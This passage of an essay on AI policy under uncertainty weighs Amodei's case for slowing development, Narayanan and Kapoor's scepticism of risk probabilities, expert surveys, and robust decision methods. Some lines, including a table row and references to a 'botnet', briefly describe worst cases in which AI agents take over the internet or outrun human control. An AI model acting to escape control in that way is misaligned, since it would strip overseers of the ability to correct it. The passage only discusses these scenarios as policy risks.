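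Amodei has both fears. He wants to slow down because of the botnet, but he calls a complete pause undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues in the sequel that America has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. This supports a slowdown shorter than America's lead, but he would have to estimate the lead to say how long the slowdown could be.

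People in China have their own worst case. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from governing AI. An analyst who wants to know whether China would join an agreement has to consider that fear.

### Refusing to use a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a good set of similar past events from which to calculate the existential risk from AI, and that the published figures make speculation look like measurement. They want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible.

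That last condition is very demanding. In the flood example, a barrier would never meet it, because building one would waste money if the town's flood risk were negligible. The most optimistic estimate alone can rule out a policy, just as the most pessimistic one determines the choice under maxmin. But some policies do pass, such as better defences against cyberattacks, which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of resilience, which helps society withstand many shocks, over tight restrictions on who may build AI.

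They also argue that restricting AI is likely to increase the risk of a catastrophe. In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if the probabilities are so unreliable. He concluded only that the uncertainty "cuts both ways", not that governments should restrict AI. He is right that "likely" is a probability claim, and so is their remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. They could defend both claims, but only with the kind of evidence they ask of people who fear AI.

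Here is what several of these arguments give a reader who wants to inspect the worst case:

| Argument | Probability | Worst case | Reason to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None | AI outruns human understanding and control | Companies expect to automate AI research soon |
| Amodei, for slowing down | None for the botnet | Agents take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | July's incident and faster progress |
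| Kokotajlo, for Plan A | About 15% even under the plan | Total catastrophe | His own judgement |
| Lawfare, for maximin | "Nontrivial" | Catastrophic harm | Regulators already act on such risks elsewhere |
| Trump, against slowing down | None | A rival wins | None beyond the slogan |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, against relying on probabilities | "Likely" | Restriction increases the danger | Their criticism of existing estimates does not establish it |

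### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys can show whether informed people hold the belief that a policy requires. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasts. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%. The participants had months to read and respond to one another's reasoning, but the two groups' medians for extinction still differed by a factor of about eight.

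The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. When it asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When it asked other researchers about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. A small change in wording apparently doubled the median answer. Both studies came before the incidents of 2026.

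These figures are still useful for rejecting extreme claims, such as the claim that no informed person believes in a 5% or 10% risk. But the researchers who answered may have made the same mistake, and the surveys do not show how much any policy would reduce the risk.

A median can also hide how uncertain each person is. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates models the steps towards a catastrophe and shows the risk as a distribution instead of one number. His best estimate is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. He argues that averages are misleading when estimates of each step range over several orders of magnitude.

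Whether an average risk estimate misleads depends on the decision. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, which averages to 10.5%. A government that must act before it knows which figure is right should use the average if it wants to minimize expected loss. If it could find out first, it should focus more on the two separate figures and on what it would lose by waiting. A doctoral researcher who commented on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, would start by finding the probabilities at which people would choose a different policy.

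### Robust methods and AI policy

No published study appears to apply Hansen and Sargent's method to an actual AI policy and display the resulting worst-case probabilities. The technology-regulation model of Koh and Sanguanmoo uses a different worst-case criterion, and Bates's distribution has no imagined opponent who tilts it. Economists still use the method for climate change. For example, *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) applies a version of it to doubts about climate damage.

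The calculation would be easy to start. Suppose a government takes the superforecasters' 0.38% as its baseline and imposes no restriction. If the loss from extinction is 2.1 times the penalty ξ, the worst-case probability of extinction is 3%, the median AI expert's figure. If the loss is 5.2 times ξ, the probability is 40%, Thomas's figure. A modest change in ξ therefore covers most of the disagreement between these estimates.

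The government would then have to repeat the calculation for the restriction it wanted to recommend, under which the worst case would be milder. It would also need estimates of how well the restriction would work and what it would cost. Few people arguing about AI policy have published either estimate.
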